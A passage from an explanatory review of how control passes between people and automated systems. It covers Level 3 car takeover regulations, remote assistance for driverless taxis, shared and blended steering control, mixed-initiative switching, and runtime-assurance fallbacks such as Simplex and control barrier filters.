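Office agents needed both a timeout and a sensible default. In a regulated Level 3 car, the timeout is at least ten seconds and the default is to stop. In the lognormal example, 99.4% of drivers would have steered or braked within ten seconds, and the car would make a controlled stop for the rest instead of crashing. It must also keep avoiding collisions during the transition, with full braking if necessary. These requirements make the car safer than the takeover experiments suggest, because in many of them drivers have seven seconds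 to avoid a crash, and the car crashes if they don't act in time.

The regulation distinguishes planned from unplanned events. A motorway exit is a planned event, and the takeover request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, waiting ten seconds for the driver and then braking gently to a stop takes about 19 seconds. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a lorry, the request has to come as soon as the system detects the problem.

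Carmakers must also ensure in advance that the driver can respond to a takeover request. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also monitor for signs that the driver is awake and available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two of these signs in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. These checks can therefore often detect a sleeping driver before an emergency.

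Similar checks apply when the driver responds. When the driver takes the wheel, the system switches off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The exception is when the driver clearly overrides the system by steering or using the pedals while holding the wheel. If a driver's sudden input would cause a collision, the car may weaken or suppress it. After the handover, the car may also reduce its steering support gradually, which is a brief form of shared control. None of these checks establishes that the driver is steering stably, which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to do in the experiment by Merat and colleagues.

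Whether the system can take control again depends on how the transfer went. After an ordinary takeover, the driver can switch the system back on once the road is suitable and the other conditions are met, so this is traded control. After a minimum-risk manoeuvre that ends in a stop, the system stays off until the next time the car is started. (A 2025 supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), revised the wording about restarts.) If we count each drive between two starts as one episode, a driver's failure to respond turns the arrangement into a one-way handoff. This restriction is sensible because a driver who has just ignored ten seconds of alarms cannot be relied on to respond to another request a minute later.

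The default has weaknesses. After a severe failure, the car can start the manoeuvre without the ten-second wait, and it may be unable to meet all of the requirements. A car that stops in its lane is also a nuisance in a traffic jam, and on a fast motorway other vehicles may hit it from behind. For this reason, only cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may use the system above 60 km/h. They should stop in the safest place they can reach, such as the hard shoulder, which isn't always free.

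A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received the draft of one of them, provisionally No. 185, on 28 July, and governments can object within six months of its notification. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

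### Why carmakers are returning to supervision

As these rules developed, the European companies that first sold eyes-off cars were withdrawing them. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in late 2021 and began selling it in the United States in 2023. It no longer offers the system in the S-Class released in January 2026 or in the updated EQS, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Padeanu reported on 23 November in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) that BMW has left its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, though it continues to develop the technology. Stellantis announced in 2025 that its system was ready and then shelved it without selling it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

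By late November 2026, none of these flagship models came with an eyes-off system. These are European companies' decisions and do not show what is on sale in China or Japan.

The main reason is that drivers could rarely use the systems. The US version of Drive Pilot worked only in heavy traffic, by day, in clear weather, on mapped motorways and at up to 64 km/h. Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year by subscription in the United States and €5,000 to €9,000 as an option in Germany. Fortune (2024) reported in April that California's motor vehicle department knew of one sale in the state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds that Mercedes had trouble obtaining lidar, a laser sensor the system needed.

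Responsibility for accidents is another reason. Mercedes was liable while Drive Pilot was active. A carmaker that accepts this liability has to show that its system can handle rare situations without a human watching, which makes testing more expensive and increases the legal risk. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible, so the carmaker can sell a system that covers far more roads with less proof that it works on all of them.

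The supervised replacements cover more driving. BMW's allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, and S&P Global Mobility (2026) says it costs a fraction of what the company's Level 3 system does. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro drives from one address to another through city streets. A related Mercedes system allows hands-free driving on approved US highways at up to 85 miles per hour. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that selected Californian customers will get early access in December 2026 and that the rest of the country will follow in spring 2027.

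*I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes Bierenkoven's 45-minute ride through San Francisco with the new system. The car dealt with a double-parked truck and a scooter rider who cut in front of it, but Bierenkoven had to take over at a construction zone. When the car drove too close to the oncoming lane, a nudge of the wheel moved it over and it stayed there. The nudge was a much smaller transfer of control than a Level 3 takeover, and the driver could make it without a request from the car because they were already watching.

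The change replaces one safety problem with another. A Level 2 driver who has been watching the road does not need to rebuild situation awareness, so they can take over as quickly as the test drivers did. But they cannot count on a takeover request or ten seconds to respond, and may have to notice the system's mistake unaided. If Bainbridge was right about vigilance, this becomes harder as the system improves, because the driver has less to do. Carmakers made the change because of demand, cost and liability, which are not evidence that supervised systems are safer.

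Mercedes does not expect to return to Level 3 soon. In February 2026 it still planned a faster version that would work at up to 81 miles per hour, WardsAuto reported. By November, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking about going directly to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. A Level 4 car would not rely on the person inside it, so a distracted driver would no longer be a problem.

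### Remote assistance and remote driving

Driverless taxis already work this way, but they still sometimes need help from a person, who is now in an office, possibly in another state. Companies use these remote workers in two quite different roles.

Waymo uses remote assistance, in which the car requests information from a person but continues to control its own movements. In remote driving, which Tesla's operators can do at low speed, a person steers and brakes over a data link.

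A remote driver must do the same work as a Level 3 driver who has just received a takeover request, but has not been in the car, cannot feel it move, and sees the road on screens. The video and the driver's commands both arrive late. Based on the average signal delays that companies reported to Senator Markey's office, the two lags total 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. In that time, a car moves about one to three metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, and would move 6 to 17 metres at 100 km/h. At low speed, a remote driver can also fall back on the move-and-wait strategy of the early teleoperation experiments. Tesla's speed limit is therefore sensible, and remote driving is better suited to moving a stuck car off a junction than to rescuing one on a motorway.

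Remote assistance avoids most of these problems because no one has to regain the feel of the steering. A delay of half a second hardly matters to someone answering a question about a blocked lane. If no answer comes, the car is still in control and can stay stopped or pull over. But a small staff can't keep up if all the cars need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company said that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller and would revise them. Staffing based on the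 average number of requests fails during rare surges, just as a takeover time budget based on the average driver fails for unusually slow drivers.

Remote assistants can also lack situation awareness, even though they never drive. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals had to judge a scene they had not been following. A narrow question can be answered quickly, but it draws attention away from the rest of the scene. The car can reject an answer, but this is a safeguard only if the car has other evidence that the answer may be wrong, and it requests help with a bus's signals because its own evidence was insufficient.

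International rules do not yet cover remote assistance. In a list of plans published by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN working group on automated driving includes it among the subjects that the original versions of the new regulations omit. Regulation 157 specifies to within seconds how a car must respond to a driver who does not answer, but companies still largely decide how long a remote assistant may take to answer and what the assistant must be able to see first.

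## Steering together and letting either side take the initiative

A driver who answers a takeover request goes from no control to full control within seconds. Shared control avoids this jump because the person and the machine steer together the whole time. It has two main forms. In command blending, a computer combines the person's and the machine's commands and executes the result. In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both apply force to the same physical control, such as a steering wheel, so the person can feel what the machine is doing and push against it.

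### Blending two commands

The usual formula for blending is

u = (1 − α) u_H + α u_R,

where u_H is the human's command, u_R is the robot's and u is the command the robot executes. The weight α runs from 0, where the human has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose a wheelchair user steers 10 degrees to the left and the chair's planner would steer 20 degrees to the left. With α = 0.3, the chair steers 13 degrees to the left.

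Choosing α is the hard part. Many systems infer the person's goal from their input and raise α as they become more confident in the guess. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) does this but caps α at 0.8, because earlier studies found that users want to keep some control. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that users often lose authority when the robot is confident, and that confidence estimates are noisy. If the designer makes the system more cautious, the system rarely helps the user.

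Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, set α without guessing a goal. Their robots learn from human corrections, and during a correction the system blends the person's movement with the robot's. The weight depends on how similar the two movements are (S), how confident the robot is (C) and how hard the person pushes (M):

α = f(S − M) × f(C − M), where f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))).

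If S and C are both 0.9 and the person pushes gently, with M = 0.2, α is 0.78 and the robot has most of the control. If the person pushes harder, with M = 0.6, α falls to 0.01. The system averages each new value of α with the previous one so that control shifts over several time steps.

The researchers compared blending with HG-DAgger, where the person takes full control during a correction. When two of the researchers gave the corrections, robots trained on the blended corrections later did better alone on four of five tasks, and by at least 30 percentage points on the two real-world tasks. Fourteen novices also finished the tasks faster with blending, although they did not rate it more highly and the robots learned less from their corrections. These results are good evidence that blending produces useful training data, but they do not establish that it is safer while the person and the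 robot are sharing control.

### Two safe commands that add up to a crash

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle, and its centre has to pass at least 1.5 metres to the left or right. The person steers to pass 2 metres to the left and the machine steers to pass 2 metres to the right. Either path is safe. If left is negative, the blended path passes at

−2(1 − α) + 2α = 4α − 2 metres.

With α = 0.5, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. It hits the obstacle at any α between 0.125 and 0.875, so capping α at 0.8 would not prevent the crash. Outside this range, one party has nearly all the control.

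Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that adjusting the weight given to each side cannot solve this problem. Similar weights cause a collision, a large weight for the machine overrides a safe human choice, and a large weight for the human leaves the person without help. These failures occur because the machine chooses its single best route before taking the person's route into account.

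Trautman's alternative is to keep several routes open and plan for both parties jointly. The person's input is treated as evidence of the path they want. In simplified form, the system looks for the human path h and machine path r with the highest score,

p(h) × q(r) × e^(−(h − r)²/2γ),

and follows r. Here p(h) is the probability that the person wants path h, and q(r) rates the safety and efficiency of path r. The last factor falls as the two paths move apart, and γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates.

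In the obstacle example, suppose the machine rates the right route 0.6 and the left route 0.4, with γ = 4. If the person clearly wants to pass on the left, the left route scores 0.4 and the right route scores 0.6 × e^(−2) = 0.08. The vehicle goes left, although the machine alone would have chosen right. The vehicle avoids the middle route because its safety rating is close to zero. If the person steers straight at the obstacle by mistake, both safe routes are equally far from their input, and the vehicle takes the right one.

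Trautman proves that blending two planned paths is optimal if the person's intention and the machine's options each form a single bell curve, but not in general if either has several peaks. The paper contains no experiments, though other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchairs. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), many probabilistic methods still model the user's intent as one bell curve centred on the current input, which cannot represent a user who might choose either of two paths.

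Users may also dislike a machine that takes their input into account but alone issues the commands. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) reports that this approach needs more computation and that users find it less comfortable, though they perform better with it in some situations. One likely reason for the discomfort is that the robot no longer directly follows their hands.

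### The debate over haptic steering

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply torque to a steering wheel that stays connected to the front wheels, and the two torques add up. If they push equally hard in opposite directions, the wheel doesn't move, so the obstacle problem remains. But the driver feels the conflict immediately and can push harder. Lane-keeping systems that nudge the wheel are a simple version already on sale.

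In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had held in front of students over ten years. De Winter lists six pitfalls of automation. Abbink argues that these pitfalls come from trading control and that haptic sharing reduces them. De Winter then argues for trading.

| Pitfall | Abbink's case for haptic sharing | De Winter's reply |
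|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the traffic or of what the automation is doing | Forces on the wheel keep the driver informed | The forces can be too weak to feel, so drivers may not know whether the system is on |
| Loss of skill | The driver keeps steering | Physical guidance can hamper the learning of movements |
| Too little work, then suddenly too much | The driver has a steady amount to do | Current systems need status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings, which add work |
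| Taking more risks because the system helps | This still happens, but designers can counteract it | Drivers in one study averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without |
| Relying on the system too much | The driver can feel the system's limits | Serious accidents are rare and usually have other causes too |
| Not using a helpful system | The driver can correct it without switching it off | Opposing forces annoy drivers, who may switch it off |

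Abbink's best evidence is a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic support stayed in their lane, while all the drivers using full automation left the road. De Winter replies that a total failure at such a bad moment is very unlikely, and that a fair comparison must include the crashes automation prevents.

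De Winter makes that comparison using Bhardwaj and colleagues' (2020) simulator experiment on emergency steering. If the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1%, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Shared control leads to more collisions because the driver still has to steer correctly.

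De Winter adds that automation alone would cause fewer crashes even if it failed in 25% of emergencies, resulting in 250 collisions. On these figures, strong guidance could cause more than 250 collisions only if drivers crashed in at least 86% of the cases where the automation steered the wrong way. Drivers who crashed that often would hardly be able to override the automation, which defeats the purpose of sharing control.

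Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act in the last second, faster than a person can, and nobody relies on them for normal driving. De Winter objects that this excludes the best counterexample. A designer can accept both positions, since a car could share the steering in normal driving and take over completely to avoid a crash.

The two also disagree less than they seem to. Abbink accepts that trading control is better once the automation is reliable enough for the carmaker to take responsibility while the system is active. Abbink objects to trading control while the driver remains responsible, as in the hands-off Level 2 systems that carmakers now prefer.

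Petermeijer concludes that the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are. Trading suits simple roads, where the car can give the driver plenty of notice and stop safely if necessary. Sharing suits roads where the automation's limits are hard to predict, though in dense city traffic the driver may have to steer alone. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, because few studies have compared the two directly.

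A 2022 test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and haptic control using the same automation. The car followed a path close to a parked car. In the traded version, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. In the haptic version, the system stayed on while drivers corrected the path, and they felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred the haptic version in these conditions. Petermeijer also cautions that there is little evidence that keeping drivers' hands on the wheel keeps their attention on driving.

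### Sharing control during a takeover

Designers can also use haptic control during the switch from automated to manual driving. In *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) tested this on 30 people in a simulator. The car drove at 100 km/h while the participant played Angry Birds on a screen. When a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, the car issued a takeover request with a time budget of five or seven seconds, and the participant had to change lanes to avoid the vehicle. In the traded version, the automation switched off as soon as the driver took over. In the haptic version, it kept guiding the wheel, but with less force. Each participant did ten takeovers with each version, for a total of 600.

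Takeover times were similar, at about 2.0 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.6 with the longer one. After the takeover, haptic support made the manoeuvre smoother, with less sideways acceleration and less variation in the car's path. Drivers also left the collision course earlier, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. The guidance always planned a four-second lane change, and a driver who took two seconds to respond to a five-second request had only three left. Drivers therefore had to steer against the guidance, turning left more sharply than it planned, and these conflicts were larger with the shorter budget.

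Four collisions occurred in the traded version and one in the haptic version. This difference is not evidence for haptic support, because in all five cases the driver had failed to respond in time, and the two versions differed only after the driver responded. In addition, 45 of the 150 traded takeovers that should have given drivers seven seconds gave them five because of an error. These were analyzed as five-second takeovers, which left groups of unequal size.

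A common objection to haptic support is that it may suddenly disengage, and someone who has learned to steer with the extra force may then steer badly. Some researchers would therefore give guidance only when the car drifts too far from its path. The experiment did not test sudden disengagement, because the support stayed on until the driver switched it off. The test by Flemisch and colleagues is more relevant because the support disappeared just before a curve, and drivers coped. However, a simulator session cannot show how months of guided driving would affect someone's skill.

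### Attention and response time

Shared control can help an attentive overseer react faster. A driver who shares the steering, for example, already has their hands on the wheel and has been following the traffic. Abbink adds that forces on the wheel engage the quick reflexes people use in walking and cycling.

In return, the overseer has to pay attention to a single machine all the time, including the long stretches when it needs no help.

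Shared control also works only with very little delay. In van Dintel's simulator, the forces on the wheel updated 1,000 times per second. In remote driving, signals are delayed, so a blended command would combine the machine's response to the current situation with the person's response to an earlier one. An overseer who is slow, remote or responsible for several machines therefore needs some form of traded control.

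### Robots that can also change who is driving

When control is traded, mixed initiative can reduce the need for constant attention because the machine can also start a switch. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested this with 16 people who drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. The operator could steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive itself. In one area, laser scanner noise made the robot worse at driving itself. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which left little attention for steering.

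A program monitored how far the robot's speed towards its goal fell short of an ideal planner's, averaged over time. The first version switched drivers whenever this shortfall passed a threshold, which happened far too often. The final version used softer boundaries and didn't switch while the robot was reversing, since whoever was driving was probably trying to get out of a difficult position.

Like a failure score, the program did not estimate whether the other party would do better. It still worked here because the experiment impaired only one party at a time. If the scanner had failed while the operator was busy, the program might have passed control back and forth without benefit.

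| Average per trial | Only the operator may switch | Only the program may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Time to finish a set of pictures | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload reported by operators | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The first column is not a fair baseline because the same people did those trials seven months before the others, when they had less practice. The other two are easier to compare because the order of the trials varied between participants. Letting either side switch saved 18 seconds over letting only the program switch, but operators found it slightly more demanding.

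When either side could switch, the program started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches. Operators who switched often in one condition also switched often in the other, and those who switched more did not tend to perform better. Many of their switches were probably habit. The program may have helped mostly as a safety net. One participant said that even a neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

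In a second experiment by Chiou and colleagues, with a real robot, the program accounted for too little of the context and conflicted with the operator over who should drive. If both sides have the authority to switch driving modes, the designer also has to decide who prevails when they disagree. Later studies kept the same two modes. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) looked at operators' attitudes, and *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* examined how much training operators need.

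### When people change roles

In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied why people switch, using a form of chess in which two partners make each move together. The "brain" chooses the type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides where it goes. Eight players from a chess club chose their role before every turn, and a chess program of intermediate strength took the other role. Of the 381 choices analyzed, 133 were switches.

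Players said they became the hand when they had too many options and the brain when they wanted to be sure that a certain piece moved. Before a switch, their gaze moved more widely over the board and the position was slightly more critical. Moves after a switch were slightly worse, losing 0.43 of a pawn on average, compared with 0.33 otherwise. Switching may have distracted the players, but they also switched in positions where mistakes did more damage. The statistical tests treated all turns as independent, although the turns came from only eight people.

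Nargund and colleagues suggest that choosing a role every turn was itself tiring, because players had to think about who should do what as well as about the position. If so, mixed initiative can tire people even when nobody switches. A system that predicted when people wanted to switch could reduce this burden, but the evidence that this can be done is weak. A model based on gaze and facial expressions was right 60.5% of the time. Players kept their role on about 65% of turns, so always predicting "no switch" would probably have been right about as often, though it would have missed every switch.

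### When a language model gives the person a turn

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision from the machine's side. A language model and a person each had a figure in a small maze, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn. The model decided whether to move its own figure or give the person the turn, with or without a recommended direction. It had the full map, while the person saw only the area around their figure.

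The researchers varied who started closer to the exit. In some episodes one route took five steps and the other seven, and in others both took five. They also tested each model alone. Four authors played the human role in 480 episodes, 120 for each model. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model let the person move first.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equally close | Person closer |
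|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models nearly always made the first move themselves unless the person was closer. Command R gave the person the first move more often overall, 42.5% of the time compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol, but not at the right times. How often an agent involves its overseer is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges when to do so. The link between ability and good judgement is only suggestive, because the study tested four models on one kind of maze, with four human players who knew the study.

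When the models gave the person the first move, they always recommended a direction. This was sensible because the person could not see the whole maze and was free to ignore the advice. But the person could not claim a turn, so the initiative was not mixed by Jiang and Arkin's definition. This mattered most with Command R, whose teams finished only 45% of the mazes even when the person started closer. The person could have reached the exit in five moves, but only if the model had given them the turns.

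## Automatic fallback controllers and when control returns

Runtime assurance relies on a computer's ability to take over a moving machine much faster than a person can. An automatic overseer checks a capable but unproven agent many times per second and overrides it before it does something unsafe. The overseer can be simple because it only has to prevent harm, not do the task well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority, since engineers often cannot verify the controller itself.

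### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed. One early motive was to upgrade the software of industrial plants that cannot afford to shut down, the problem behind *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Simplex has three parts:

- The capable controller does the task well but comes with no guarantee of safety. It may be a neural network, complex software or a person.
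- The fallback controller takes over when necessary and is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The decision module checks the system at short intervals and chooses which of the two controllers acts.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the secondary one could also handle.

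The design depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

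At each step, the decision module predicts the state the proposed command would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable region, the system executes the command; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The system is still in the recoverable region when this happens, so the fallback can keep it safe. A system that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, whatever the capable controller proposes.

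Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards an obstacle, and the fallback brakes with deceleration a. If braking begins after a delay of t seconds, the handover must come at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², braking takes 40 metres. The rest depends on who brakes.

| Who brakes | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Handover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
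| Fallback controller | 0.1 s | 2 m | 42 m |
| Driver with an average takeover time | 2.7 s | 54 m | 94 m |
| Driver who needs ten seconds | 10 s | 200 m | 240 m |

A car can also combine a takeover request with an automatic fallback. If it issues the request 240 metres from the obstacle, the driver has 9.9 seconds to act before the car reaches the 42-metre point. The fallback brakes only if the driver has not acted by then, much as in the minimum-risk manoeuvre of a Level 3 car.

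For a car on a straight road, the recoverable region is a one-line formula. For more complex machines, engineers either calculate the region in advance or have the decision module simulate the fallback from the predicted state at each decision. Calculating in advance makes the check fast, but the methods tend to underestimate the region, so the fallback takes over too early. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings but needs more computing power during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for a wheeled robot that a learned controller steers along a path. The method calculates many small regions in advance and assembles the relevant ones while the robot drives. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, so the overseer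 adds almost no delay.

The fallback does not always need advance proof either. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In such a design, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback can keep proposing routes to a known safe state while a monitor checks each one. If the fallback fails to find a new route, the system can still follow the last one that passed.

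### Giving control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original Simplex design, a capable controller that proposed an unrecoverable command lost control until a person re-enabled it. If no one does, the switch is a one-way handoff. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish fallbacks by purpose. A reversionary controller finishes the task in a simpler way, while a recovery controller handles an emergency and returns control as soon as possible.

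A permanent switch is sensible if the unsafe command points to a lasting fault, such as corrupted software. But the fallback may also need to take over from a good controller, for example when a gust of wind pushes a drone towards a building. Once the drone is clear, there is little benefit in shutting out the original controller for the rest of the episode.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, worked out how to return control without losing the safety guarantee. SOTER is a programming framework for robots whose decision module runs once every Δ seconds. It uses two nested regions, "safe" and "safer", and these rules:

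- Hand over to the fallback if any possible sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.
- Return control only when the robot is in the safer region, from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The decision module looks two periods ahead because its next check is one period away and the fallback then needs time to act. Desai and colleagues prove that the robot always stays in the safe region if the fallback alone would keep it there and every component runs on schedule. When control returns to the capable controller, the robot is safe for at least two periods. The next check comes after one, which leaves a period for the fallback to start if that check detects danger. The proof assumes nothing about the capable controller except which commands it can issue.

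A separate condition ensures that control returns. From every safe state, the fallback must eventually bring the robot into the safer region and keep it there for at least one period. Safety does not depend on this condition, so a fallback that only stops the robot could satisfy the safety proof and still leave the robot stuck.

The proof also allows frequent switching, since it guarantees the capable controller only one period of control before the next handover. When Desai and colleagues tested a drone's flight control, they chose the largest safer region that the proof permits, so control returned at the same boundary where it had passed to the fallback. For the battery, they used hysteresis, as in the robots that call for human help, and set the two thresholds much further apart. The fallback landed the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and normal flight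 resumed only above 85%.

With the capable controller alone, the drone flew a route between four points in 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 with the fallback alone. Desai and colleagues did not test a permanent switch to the fallback. Judging by these times, a drone that switched permanently near the start of 100 flights would need about 40 minutes to finish them, instead of 23 with SOTER.

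They also simulated 104 hours of flight. The capable controller was in charge more than 96% of the time, and the fallback prevented 109 potential failures. There were still 34 crashes, or about one every three hours. In each case the decision module had switched in time, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. The theorem assumes that every component runs on schedule, so these crashes do not contradict it. Desai and colleagues expect an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent them.

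### Checking whether the agent will do better

Phan and colleagues add retraining to Simplex. While the fallback is in control, a neural network continues to output commands, but the system does not execute them. Retraining penalises the unrecoverable ones, so the network is less likely to repeat its mistake when it regains control.

They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop and must keep another 0.21 metres clear. The fallback therefore takes over if the next 0.1-second step would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle. Control returns only when that distance is at least 0.81 metres. The rover needs at least five steps to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the fallback cannot take over again for at least four steps. Braking alone would leave the rover too close to the obstacle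 for control to return, so the fallback also turns it in a safe direction and drives it away.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Afterwards, Phan and colleagues tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining had reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings.

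The second system was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already given. The only fallback is to turn the pump off early enough to keep blood sugar above the lower limit. Leaving it off permanently would also be dangerous, because the patient would eventually need insulin again, so keeping the patient safe requires returning control.

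The artificial pancreas simulates what the network would do over the next ten time steps and returns control only if none of the network's commands would trigger the fallback. SOTER checks only whether the state is safe enough. Checking the network's likely behaviour as well can avoid returning control when the fallback would soon have to take over again, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

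### Changing each command as little as possible

A safety filter lets the agent keep control and corrects only its unsafe commands. If the agent proposes command u_A, the filter executes the command u that

minimises (u − u_A)², subject to u being safe.

A common way to define "safe" uses a control barrier function, h, which is zero at the edge of the recoverable region and positive inside it. The filter requires

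dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

so h may fall quickly when it is large but must stop falling as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how late the filter intervenes.

For the braking car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2a). If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 per second, the filter sets these limits at 20 m/s:

| Distance to the obstacle | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
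|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the agent is already braking at 3 m/s² when the car is 50 metres away, the filter changes nothing. If the agent commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. A Simplex fallback would do nothing until the car was 42 metres away and then brake fully.

Engineers disagree about whether switching or filtering gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can make a system alternate abruptly between two controllers, and that filters avoid this. Jäger and colleagues object that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a filter's constraint on and off, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the machinery. In the braking example, the filter is smoother. An error of two metres in the measured distance changes its limit by only 0.5 m/s², while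 the same error near a single switching threshold could change the command from full throttle to full braking. A larger α would make the filter more sensitive to such errors.

According to *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a filter that changes commands as little as possible can hold a robot safely at the edge of an obstacle without giving it a way round. The agent keeps proposing to go straight ahead, and the closest safe command is to stay put. The paper proposes favouring safe commands that lead past the obstacle and back to the original path. *FAITH* (2026) points out that the minimal-change rule also gives no way to choose the least harmful command when no safe one exists.

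A correction can also put a learned controller in a situation that its training did not cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this problem in robots that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. If people have only demonstrated the direct path to a cup, a robot may be unable to continue after a filter pushes it sideways. Huang and colleagues therefore used the same number of demonstrations but varied the paths, curving some and shifting others left or right. In the best case, their robot completed the task safely 90% of the time, compared with 0% for the baseline.

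This matters for Simplex too, since a fallback can leave the agent somewhere unfamiliar. The distance to the nearest obstacle indicates whether returning control is safe, but not whether the agent can finish the task from there.

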